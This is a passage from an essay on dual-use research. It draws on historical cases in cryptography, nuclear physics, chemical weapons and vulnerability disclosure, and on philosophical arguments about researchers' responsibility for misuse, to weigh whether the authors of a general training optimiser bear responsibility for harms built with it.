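The NSA had more success with a discovery that outsiders had not yet made. Around 1974 a team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 for civilian use. DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds of mixing. The NSA had pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each lost bit halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 1/256 of the work of trying every 64-bit key.

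The government published the DES cipher but not the reasoning behind its design, and many people suspected a hidden trapdoor. Twenty years later, Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team, explained the reasoning in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The team had discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had built DES to resist it. Publishing the reasoning would have revealed the attack.

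The method follows the difference between two messages as the cipher scrambles them both. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. When both messages meet the same key, the key cancels out:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

For example, 1100 and 1010 differ by 0110. Combining each with the key 0111 gives 1011 and 1101, which still differ by 0110. The attacker can therefore track the difference without knowing the key.

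DES next sends the bits through lookup tables called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. An attacker looks for output differences that occur more often than chance would suggest. In one S-box, a particular input difference produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, whereas an even spread would give 2. The attacker can work out parts of the key by chaining such patterns through the rounds and checking them against the encrypted messages.

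IBM chose its tables so that long chains would be very unlikely. Outsiders later worked out how to use differential cryptanalysis against the full cipher, but they estimated that a machine holding the key would have to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages of the attacker's choosing, which made the attack impractical. After talks with the NSA, the team kept the technique secret because it worked against many other ciphers, which lacked this protection, and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

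Outside researchers rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a short version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher, by comparing related messages, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published an attack on a newer version. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on the problem since 1988, then published the general method. Their *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* says that the designers of many ciphers after DES had relied on "ad-hoc heuristic arguments".

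The secret therefore lasted about fifteen years. Coppersmith doesn't say how much intelligence it produced, and the NSA has little reason to publish a figure. The harm is easier to see. Designers kept building ciphers without knowing about a major weakness, and their customers trusted those ciphers. DES users benefited from the secret knowledge, but nobody could tell them so, and suspicion of DES lingered even though its tables were unusually well made.

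Like a training method, differential cryptanalysis works on many targets, including ones its inventors never considered. But its most obvious use is to break ciphers, whereas a better optimiser has no obvious harmful use. Conditions were also unusually good for keeping it secret, since its inventors agreed to do so and few people outside government were studying the subject. Once more people outside government began studying it, several came close to the same idea within about two years.

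### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. He sued after officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the paper, the source code or even instructions in English.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, decided in May 1999, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged the requirement to get an export licence before posting encryption source code online. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before publication, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. The rules by then exempted printed code but covered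 the same code on a floppy disk. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but there was no time limit after a referral, and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. Under the ruling, a licensing scheme might still be allowed if it had short deadlines, gave prompt access to a judge, and required the government to go to court and prove its case.

That September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger panel never decided the constitutional question. A 1997 district court ruling for Bernstein remains the leading case on encryption and free speech, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)*. The code for a new optimiser would have a similar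 claim to protection, because researchers read it to learn how the method works. Such protection would restrict only the American government, and authors could still choose to withhold their code.

### Fission papers and data "born secret"

Physicists tried voluntary secrecy long before cryptographers did. In early 1939 they had just learned that uranium nuclei could split, and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use this to build a bomb. Whether a bomb was possible depended on how many neutrons each split released, since those neutrons might split other nuclei. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard proposed secrecy to him.

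Szilard and his friends still worked out a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Leading British and American physicists agreed, and even Fermi went along.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not join the pact, and that one refusal was enough to defeat the plan. The team doubted that everyone would comply, feared losing credit and funding, and had seen a misleading press report that suggested the secret was already out. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

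A second attempt to restrict fission papers succeeded in June 1940, when France was falling and refusing to cooperate was harder to defend. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, asked American journals to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones among a small group, promising their authors later publication with the original date. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

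One withheld result may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that claim, but the case is good evidence that withholding a single measurement can help, at least when a rival has got it wrong.

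The committee came too late for a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who reported that month the first step towards making plutonium, which can be used in bombs. They had not noticed that their work was connected with fission.

After the war Congress replaced voluntary secrecy with law. The Atomic Energy Act covers "Restricted Data", meaning all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. The data stay restricted until the government removes them from the category. People often call such information "born secret" because the law covers it from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

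In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said that all his sources were unclassified. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the Western District of Wisconsin accepted that the article would not enable anyone to build a bomb in a basement. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by offering "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would be serious, but that wrongly allowing publication could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

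The injunction applied only to the magazine and its staff, and it drew other people's attention to the subject. It lasted six months and nineteen days. During that time, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. After another letter explaining the secret appeared in print, the government gave up, and the magazine published the article in November.

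### Forbidden purposes in chemistry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that suit that purpose. Chemists call this the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, but The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that it becomes a weapon when someone releases it to hurt people. The question of whether chlorine counts as a chemical weapon arose after the attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018.

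The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but these only identify what inspectors should check. They do not define chemical weapons. A government that invents a new nerve agent therefore gains nothing from its absence from the lists, as the treaty's enforcement body explains in the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*

The treaty's duties fall mainly on member states, which must declare and destroy weapons and pass laws that bind their own citizens. It sets up no system for reviewing chemistry papers, and chemists may generally publish a synthesis that a poisoner could follow. The weakness of judging chemicals by their purpose is that purpose is hard to see until late, so inspectors have to infer it from quantities, equipment and records. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals,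 and that automated laboratories could change the signs inspectors rely on. The purpose criterion would still apply to whatever those laboratories made, but enforcing it would depend on someone detecting the misuse.

### Deadlines for software flaws

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, and publishes the details after the vendor has written a fix. This is called coordinated disclosure. The finder sets a deadline because the vendor might otherwise leave the flaw unfixed for years.

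Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, did much to make 90 days the usual limit. Until November 2026, its *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users another 30 to install it. Vendors had only seven days if attackers were already using the flaw. In July 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire (Willis, 2025).

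The deadlines seem to have worked. By its own figures, Google Project Zero (2019) had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines, and one vendor's responses had become 40% faster over seven years. The team could not order vendors to act, but they evidently believed that it would publish.

AI has now disrupted disclosure timelines. Silvanovich argues in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that attackers can find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from a fix almost immediately, so the extra 30 days give users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero will publish after 90 days whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. It will cut that limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets 30 days for serious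 flaws and 45 for others. Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan, which lets software maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

The delay before disclosure is useful because the vendor can fix the flaw before most attackers hear of it. A similar arrangement might have worked for differential cryptanalysis, with cipher designers warned privately, but warning foreign designers would have given up the advantage the NSA wanted to keep. With a new optimiser, there is no vendor who could remove the hazard before publication.

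### The exemption for fundamental research

By the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring technology from universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1982 that universities were a minor source of the leaks. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill science and eventually weaken the country.

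President Reagan's administration largely accepted this. National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, the government must classify it. The funding agency must consider whether classification is needed before awarding a grant and review the project periodically afterwards. Scientists may publish unclassified work freely unless a statute restricts it.

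The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Defense Department later reaffirmed that classification is the only appropriate control. A related exemption in export rules lets universities share fundamental research with foreign colleagues without a licence. One early critic, in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, still saw a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

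The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, which excludes companies' proprietary research. A university team's optimiser would therefore qualify, unless the same optimiser were developed as a trade secret. The exemption depends on the habit of publishing, regardless of how dangerous the result is. An agency could still classify the university's project, but it would have to explain why a faster way to train models, developed for no particular weapon or target, was a national secret.

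### Objects, purposes and outcomes

| Rule | Trigger | Duty-holder | What is withheld, and for how long | How it fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography review, 1981 | Object: a manuscript on cryptography | The author, with advice from the NSA | Whatever the author agrees to cut or delay | Few disputes; fell apart after about a decade |
| Silence on differential cryptanalysis | Outcome: loss of an intelligence advantage | IBM and the NSA | The method, for about 15 years | Outsiders rediscovered it |
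| Encryption licensing, 1990s | Object: encryption software | The person exporting it | Code, until officials grant a licence | Courts ruled against it; the government relaxed it in 2000 |
| Fission review, 1940 | Object: a paper on fission | Authors, editors and a scientists' committee | Sensitive papers, with publication promised later | Worked in the United States, after the 1939 pact failed |
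| Restricted Data | Object: data on listed nuclear subjects | Anyone who has the data | The data, until the government releases them | Failed to keep Morland's article secret |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose: use as a weapon | Member states | No general limit on publication | Covers new chemicals, but inspectors must infer purpose |
| Coordinated disclosure | Object: a flaw in a product | The finder reports; the vendor fixes | Details, usually for 90 days, soon for 30 | Vendors speeded up; AI is shortening the wait |
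| NSDD-189 | Outcome: harm to national security | The funding agency | Classified results, until declassified | Protects most university research |

Object triggers are the easiest to apply, because an author can tell whether a paper concerns fission or ciphers. They work best when the category is small or nearly everything in it is sensitive. A category such as "training methods" would cover the optimiser but also much of machine learning, so reviewers would spend nearly all their time on papers that posed no unusual risk.

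A purpose trigger would let the university team publish, since it wanted cheaper training, and would apply to the criminals who later used a model for extortion. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't limit what strangers can do with a published method, whatever the team intended.

Outcome triggers can cover hazards that nobody has listed, and biosecurity policy now combines them with a test of how serious the consequences could be. But they depend on prediction, and experts failed to foresee what Rivest's proposal or the McMillan and Abelson paper would lead to. A reviewer could easily predict the optimiser's immediate effect, which is to cut training compute by one third, but would have to decide whether that saving is itself a harm or becomes one only when somebody uses it to build something dangerous.

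## When a researcher answers for what others do with a result

Rules on dangerous research depend on the moral assumption that scientists can owe something to people harmed by someone else. This assumption isn't obvious, because a criminal who uses a published method chose to commit the crime, and the method's inventor usually never meets the criminal or the victims. There is still a case for holding the inventor partly responsible, but it is much stronger for some kinds of research than for others.

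### Blame and the duty to take care

To blame someone is to find fault with what they did after a harm has occurred. A duty of care applies beforehand, and people can breach it without hurting anyone. A virologist who leaves a freezer of dangerous samples unlocked has done wrong even if nobody opens it. If a thief gets in despite every reasonable precaution, the virologist doesn't deserve blame. The distinction also matters in practice. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) warns that people sometimes use "dual use" as an accusation, which makes scientists keep quiet about risks instead of thinking about them.

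The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), bases scientists' duty of care on the duty everyone has to others. People are reckless if they knowingly impose an unreasonable risk on others, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. On this view, producing knowledge does not exempt scientists from that duty. They could rely on outside overseers to foresee the risks, but they would then have to let the overseers direct their research.

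Kuhlau and colleagues, in *Taking Due Care* (2008), ask which duties can reasonably be expected of life scientists. They think that preventing bioterrorism is beyond a scientist's responsibility, but that scientists should consider the possible bad consequences of their work, guard sensitive materials and knowledge, and report suspicious activity. They limit these duties to harm that is foreseeable and highly probable.

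"Highly probable" seems too strict a standard, because the worst outcomes in biology are unlikely. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, suggest a crude measure of danger that multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be. By that measure, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths counts as 100 deaths, which is worth some precautions. They also hold that freedom of inquiry is a human right, so research is permissible unless there is a special reason against it. Substantial danger can be such a reason even if the researcher has only good intentions.

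Some scientists have denied that they have any duty to consider misuse. The Nobel laureate Roger Guillemin said that the use and misuse of knowledge were the responsibility of politicians, engineers and technologists. Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this position scientific isolationism. One defence is that knowledge is good in itself. Douglas replies that something can be good in itself and also dangerous. If the value of knowledge outweighed everything else, society should fund hospitals and schools only to the extent that they helped science.

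### The argument and its premises

The argument for holding a researcher partly responsible for a misuse has four premises:

- The researcher's work contributed to the harm.
- The researcher could have foreseen the harm.
- The researcher could have avoided it at reasonable cost.
- The misuser's free choice does not cancel the researcher's share of responsibility.

Blame requires all of these. A duty of care applies before any harm occurs, so it requires similar things, but with a risk of harm instead of actual harm.

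In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Seumas Miller sets out a "no means to harm" principle, under which people should not foreseeably provide others with the means to intentionally do great harm, assuming the others would do it if they had the chance. Miller allows exceptions, such as giving guns to the police.

### Did the work contribute?

One objection to holding researchers responsible for every crime their work contributes to is that too many other people contribute as well. A bioterrorist's chemistry teacher contributed to the attack, as did the company that built the laboratory's microscopes. If contributing were enough to make someone responsible, hardly anyone would be innocent. A researcher can also say that another team would soon have published the same result.

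Miller's chapter answers the first complaint with a test of whether the work added a new means of doing great harm. Inventing the baseball bat did not, because people have always hit each other with solid objects, but inventing gunpowder did, and explosives can also kill on a much larger scale. This test excludes the chemistry teacher but not someone who writes a recipe for a more dangerous virus.

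Miller counts a means as new if it differs in kind or in quantity, and including quantity makes the test harder to apply. A method that makes an old crime slightly cheaper changes the quantity, but it would be odd to compare it to the invention of gunpowder. An optimiser that cuts training compute by a third does so for every use of training, including harmful ones, without creating a new kind of harm. Whether it contributes enough to matter depends on how much the saved compute lets a misuser do.

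### Could the researcher have foreseen the harm?

Thomas Douglas gives two reasons why foresight is difficult. Scientists don't know what a project will discover, or they wouldn't need to do it, and they don't know who will use the discovery or for what. Miller and Selgelid doubt that anyone could realistically have predicted that the mousepox work would suggest a way to make vaccine-resistant smallpox.

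Experts also overestimate how well they can predict. According to Michael Smithson's chapter in the same collection, when researchers ask people for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the right answer, the range typically contains it less than half the time. People are especially likely to underestimate events that nobody has thought of, the ones a reviewer of dangerous research most needs to anticipate.

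Foresight is still useful when outcomes are uncertain. Thomas Douglas draws a comparison with a government deciding whether to let a company sell weapons to rebels in a civil war. Nobody can predict where all the weapons will end up, yet few people would excuse the government from thinking about it. Misuse of a result is more likely when there is a known way to turn it into a weapon and a known group that wants one.

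Researchers can also fail to foresee a harm that was foreseeable. The drug-discovery researchers whose model produced a list of candidate poisons had spent years predicting toxicity and had even worked with neurotoxins and Ebola. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that they had not considered misuse until an international security conference invited them to speak about it. It seems that a reasonable person in their position could have noticed the risk, and one question from an outsider was enough to reveal it.

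Miller and Selgelid divide the task of predicting harm among biologists, who can judge whether an experiment might produce something dangerous, security experts, who can judge whether anyone would turn it into a weapon, and public health experts, who can estimate how many people would fall ill. A researcher working alone is usually qualified to make only the first of these judgements. It would be unfair to blame researchers for failing to predict what only an intelligence agency could know, but reasonable to expect them to recognise when to ask for help.

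### Could the researcher have avoided it at reasonable cost?

A researcher can nearly always prevent the misuse of a result by not producing it, but this also gives up the benefits, which may be much more likely than the harm. Assessing the risks of every possible use of every experiment would also leave scientists less time for science.

Smithson's chapter shows how the cost of stopping research determines how much risk to accept. Let the best outcome, in which the research goes ahead and nobody misuses it, have a value of 1. Let the worst, in which it goes ahead and somebody does, have a value of 0. In a simple case, stopping the research rules out misuse and has a value V between these. If p is the probability of misuse, going ahead has an expected value of 1 − p, so it is better than stopping when 1 − p > V. In terms of the odds against misuse, this means

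(1 − p)/p > V/(1 − V)

Suppose a regulator allows research only if the odds against misuse are at least 100 to 1. That makes sense only if stopping the research gives up about 1% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. If stopping would give up a third of that difference, odds of 2 to 1 are enough. People who demand very long odds are therefore assuming that the possible harm is vastly greater than the lost benefits, which may well be true for a pandemic virus.

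The choice gets easier when regulation is a third option. In one of Smithson's examples, regulated research has a value of 0.99 without misuse and 0.1 with it, while stopping the research has a value of about 0.69 either way. The best policy is to stop the research if the odds against misuse are below 2 to 1, regulate it if they are between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1, and leave it unregulated if they are higher. Regulation in this example only slightly reduces the damage from misuse, but it is still worth having because it takes away very little of the research's value when there is no misuse.

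Miller and Selgelid likewise recommend looking for a new option before accepting a painful trade-off. They suggest, for example, publishing findings without the details that would let just anyone repeat the experiment. That approach failed with the bird flu papers a few years later. Looking for alternatives before the experiment is more promising. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* asks scientists to consider whether a different approach could bring similar benefits with less risk. If a virologist can answer the same question with a harmless strain, using a deadly one is hard to justify.

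Thomas Douglas suggests two ways to reduce the burden on scientists of assessing how their research might be misused. They could consult a specialist agency or use simple rules of thumb, such as paying more attention to research with an obvious military application. A rule of thumb will miss some hazards, but it takes only a few minutes to apply.

### Does the misuser's choice cancel the researcher's share?

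Some people hold that a researcher is not responsible when someone else freely and deliberately uses a result to commit a crime. On this view, the misuser could have decided otherwise and the researcher had no control over that decision, so holding the researcher responsible would punish one person for another's wrongdoing. This is a serious objection, and it explains why people don't blame a locksmith for every burglary.

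The usual reply is that one person's guilt doesn't remove anyone else's. Thomas Douglas points out that arms manufacturers also say they intend no misuse and aren't directly responsible for it, and that most people find this unconvincing. Miller concludes that another person's intervention may diminish a researcher's responsibility without removing it. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, approaches the question through complicity, the responsibility of someone who helps with another person's wrong. An accomplice deserves some blame, though usually less than the person who commits the crime.

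The more someone has to add to a result to misuse it, the less the researcher should have to answer for the misuse. A person following complete instructions for a poison supplies little beyond the ingredients and the intention. But if someone spends years turning a general principle into a weapon, they have done most of the work, and the researcher who discovered the principle is less responsible for the harm.

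Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that researchers should have limited responsibility for the systems they build, like that of parents for their children. They warn that if researchers were liable for everything a system might do in the future, people would forever treat the technology as an extension of its creator. They call this the "infantilization of technology". They would instead spread responsibility among the people who design a model, choose its data, add its safety controls, sell access to it and use it.

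The comparison with parents is imperfect. Parents answer for less as their children grow up because the children become responsible for themselves. Grinbaum and Adomaitis insist that a chatbot can't become responsible for itself, since it isn't a moral agent. Any responsibility its makers give up must therefore pass to someone else, such as the company that sells it or the customer who uses it. If nobody specifies who takes over, limiting the makers' responsibility leaves no one responsible for some harms.

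### A thousand small contributions

Suppose a thousand papers each cut the compute needed for training by 0.1%. Together they reduce it to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original amount. Removing any one paper would raise the final amount by about 0.1%. If this reduction then makes some disaster possible, every author can truthfully say that their own paper made almost no difference.

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases a thousand victims' pain by an amount too small to notice, and together they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

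Miller's chapter describes five men who each stab a sixth man once and kill him. Each is fully responsible for the death, even though no single wound was necessary or sufficient. But Miller thinks that people who each contribute very little, as part of a very large group over a long period, may have only partial and minimal responsibility, and gives the scientists who worked on the human genome project as an example. The researchers behind a thousand papers on training resemble the genome scientists much more than the stabbers, because they share at most the goal of better training and have no common plan to hurt anyone.

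Thomas Douglas suggests that individuals may still have a reason not to join a group that does wrong together. Many people think this way about their carbon footprints, although one person's emissions hardly affect the climate. But this argument works only if the group is doing wrong. Parfit's torturers cause only pain, whereas better training methods lead to medical tools as well as extortion schemes, and people disagree about whether they are harmful overall.

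When many researchers each contribute slightly to a harm, each may bear very little blame. A duty of care is different, because people can act as a group to prevent a harm that none of them could prevent alone. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible. Any of them could have broken the voluntary pause, but it lasted a year. Machine learning has far too many researchers for a similar informal agreement. Any duty to monitor the combined effect of many papers must therefore fall mainly on organizations that can see and influence them, such as funders and conferences.

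### When others neglect their duties

Scientists could concentrate on science and leave larger bodies, such as expert agencies, to assess how people might misuse it. Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a division of moral labour. Another example is a defence lawyer, who argues for the client and leaves the court to reach a fair verdict. Thomas Douglas sees advantages in such a division for science, because an agency could employ security specialists and assess a whole type of research at once. But scientists are excused from assessing misuse only if the agency actually does it. Even then, he thinks, scientists should make at least a quick assessment when there is a clear and severe risk, since this would happen rarely and take little effort.

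There is good reason to doubt that the other parties are doing their part. *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026) argues that few if any of those with duties towards such research fulfil them. It collects studies showing that few life scientists have biosafety training, few journals have editors experienced in such research, and very few universities have committees to evaluate it. It concludes that this research may be unethical even if nobody has acted maliciously.

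The evidence shows that oversight is patchy, but the article's conclusion is harder to accept. The article compares oversight to slices of Swiss cheese, each covering holes in the others, yet it also argues that one party's failure can undermine the whole system. If the slices do back each other up, a missing one makes research riskier without making every project wrong. The article also treats proposals for reform as a sign that current risks are unacceptable, but people often propose improvements to things that are already tolerable.

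Patchy oversight makes it harder for researchers to say that preventing misuse is somebody else's job, but it doesn't make the whole job theirs. Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*, warn against making researchers compensate for missing laws on the systems that companies deploy. They suggest that a researcher's responsibility may depend on how close the work is to practical use, and on whether it makes very new applications possible or only improves existing methods. By both tests, the inventors of an optimiser would have less responsibility than the designers of a new surveillance system.

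### A virus, a kitchen knife and an optimiser

A virologist who publishes full instructions for making a human poxvirus resistant to vaccines gives an attacker much of what they need to know. The danger is obvious, and withholding the instructions would do little harm compared with an epidemic. The premise about free choice is the weakest here, because an attacker would still have to decide to kill people. The attacker would deserve most of the blame, which reduces the virologist's share but doesn't remove it. The premise about foresight did not hold for the mousepox team until its results came in, so its duty of care over publication began only then.

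A knife-maker contributes to some stabbings and can foresee that they will happen. The premise that the maker could reasonably prevent them is weaker, since a knife that couldn't cut a person would be useless for cutting meat. But this could change with the design. Grinbaum and Adomaitis take their figure on knife crime from a 2005 article by Hern and colleagues, British doctors who called for a ban on selling long, pointed kitchen knives. The chefs they asked said the point was not essential. If a blunt tip would save lives and cooks would hardly miss the point, manufacturers may have a duty to consider the change, even though the attacker is still to blame for a stabbing.

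The researchers who devised the optimiser can't release a version that trains only harmless models. Their one effective precaution is to withhold the method, which would also deny it to legitimate users such as hospitals. The premise that they could reasonably prevent misuse is therefore weak, unless the expected harm is very large. The premise that they could foresee misuse is only half true, because they can be almost certain that somebody will misuse some model trained with their method, but they can't tell who will do it or how. The developer who published the weights and the criminals who adapted the model for extortion both knew much more than these researchers about what it could do.

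This makes it hard to blame the researchers for the extortion. There is less reason to excuse them from considering misuse, since discussing it would take only an afternoon. But they would probably find no particular danger to guard against, only the general question of whether to make training cheaper for everyone.

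## How a general training improvement differs from a specific harmful capability

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, must complete a checklist that includes a question about the work's effects on society. For 2026, NeurIPS told them to point out any "direct path" from their research to a harmful use. A paper that improves image generation might mention deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people. But authors don't need to point out that "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks" could help people train deepfake models faster. The university team has invented such an algorithm, so it can leave misuse out of its paper under this rule. This exemption is reasonable only if an optimiser differs from a deepfake generator in ways that should affect what its authors have to consider.

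### What conferences tell authors

NeurIPS (2021) introduced the checklist in March 2021. The exemption for optimisers was in it by 2022 and has hardly changed since, but the surrounding advice has become milder. In 2022 NeurIPS warned authors that "being foundational does not imply that research has no societal impacts" and told them to mention a direct path to harm "even if it's not specific to your work". Neither phrase is in the 2026 version. NeurIPS now tells authors who identify a harm that they "could" also discuss ways to reduce it, whereas in 2022 it told them they "should".

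Authors who use the exemption must still answer the question, and if they answer "no" or "not applicable", they must explain why in a sentence or two. "Not applicable" would be hard to defend for the optimiser, because it means that the work has no effect on society, and cheaper training affects many people. Answering "no", with a note that the method is generic, would be more honest.

NeurIPS also lists "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among the ways to reduce harm, so the optimiser could count as a remedy. This made more sense in 2022, when the examples of harm included the environmental impact of training huge models. The 2026 examples no longer mention the environment, but efficiency is still on the list of remedies. A method that makes training cheaper for everyone saves electricity on a given run, but it does not stop deepfakes.

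ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, adapted largely from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, gives language technology researchers different advice. It keeps the remark that much research is foundational, but it encourages authors to discuss risks whenever they see "a path" to an application, direct or not, and makes no exception for optimisers. The same paper might therefore call for a paragraph on misuse at a language conference but not at NeurIPS.

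NeurIPS doesn't define a direct path beyond giving its two examples. Five questions make the idea more precise:

- How many further steps separate the result from harm?
- Does the result help harmful uses more than harmless ones?
- What else would a misuser have to supply?
- Could a reviewer name the harm in advance?
- Could anyone aim a safeguard at it?

### Steps to harm and the balance of gains

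A reviewer counts the steps by listing what people would still have to do before the result hurt anyone. In the extortion case, a developer had to train a model with the optimiser and publish the weights, and criminals then had to adapt the model and run the scheme. With a finished image generator, someone only has to describe a picture and post it. The count is rough, because one step may take an afternoon and another several years. It is still useful because, at each step, somebody could decide to stop or somebody else could intervene.

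Whether a result favours harmful uses is easier to discuss with a ratio. Let G be the factor by which a method cuts the cost of a task, which is 1.5 for the optimiser and the compute used in training. Then

R = G(harmful tasks) / G(ordinary tasks)

R is the factor by which a method reduces the resources needed for a harmful use, divided by the factor for a beneficial use. The optimiser reduces compute by a factor of 1.5 whether a developer is training a model to read scans or to write fraudulent emails, so R = 1.5/1.5 = 1. In a hypothetical case where a specialised chemistry model reduced the resources needed to design a poison by a factor of 12, but those needed to design a medicine by a factor of only 1.2, R would be 10. In another hypothetical case, where a safety technique doubled the resources needed to get harmful help from a model and left ordinary help unchanged, R would be 0.5.

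A method with a ratio of 1 can still be harmful. One that cut the resources needed for every task by a factor of 100 would also have a ratio of 1, and it would matter far more than the optimiser. Some people think such broad gains in capability are themselves the main danger. The ratio can't show whether they are right, because it measures only which uses a method favours.

The ratio of a method's gains on harmful tasks to its gains on ordinary ones also depends on the measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a method raises a model's success rate from 20% to 30% on harmful tasks and from 60% to 66% on ordinary ones. The gains are 10 and 6 percentage points, a ratio of about 1.7. Measured as the relative increase in successes, they are 50% and 10%, a ratio of 5. Measured as the relative reduction in failures, they are 12.5% and 15%, a ratio of about 0.8. An author could use the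 last ratio to argue that the method favours harmless uses, and a critic could use the other two to argue the opposite. Anyone who reports such a ratio should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results.

### What a misuser must add

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses "sufficiency" to mean how much of what an attacker needs is in a publication. Publications range from those that contain everything to those that take a large investment in resources and additional knowledge to use. Sufficiency differs from the number of steps between a publication and harm, since a recipe may be one step from harm and still require a material that hardly anyone can get.

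The optimiser is far from enough to cause any harm by itself, and how much it helps a harmful project depends on training's share of the project's cost. If training makes up 60% of the cost of building an automated fraud tool, saving a third of the compute cuts the total by 20%. If training makes up 3% of the cost of a biological weapon, with most of the rest spent on laboratory work, the total falls by 1%. (Both shares are invented.) A vaccine project with the same balance of costs would also save 1%, because the saving doesn't depend on whether the project is harmful.

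### Naming the harm and guarding against it

Almost anyone can name a vague harm that a method might contribute to. Kaffee and colleagues propose a checklist on which language researchers state whether their code, data or models could be used for surveillance, military purposes, oppression or manipulation. The inventors of an optimiser, or of any other general method, would have to answer yes to all four, so a reviewer couldn't use their answers to decide which papers deserve a closer look.

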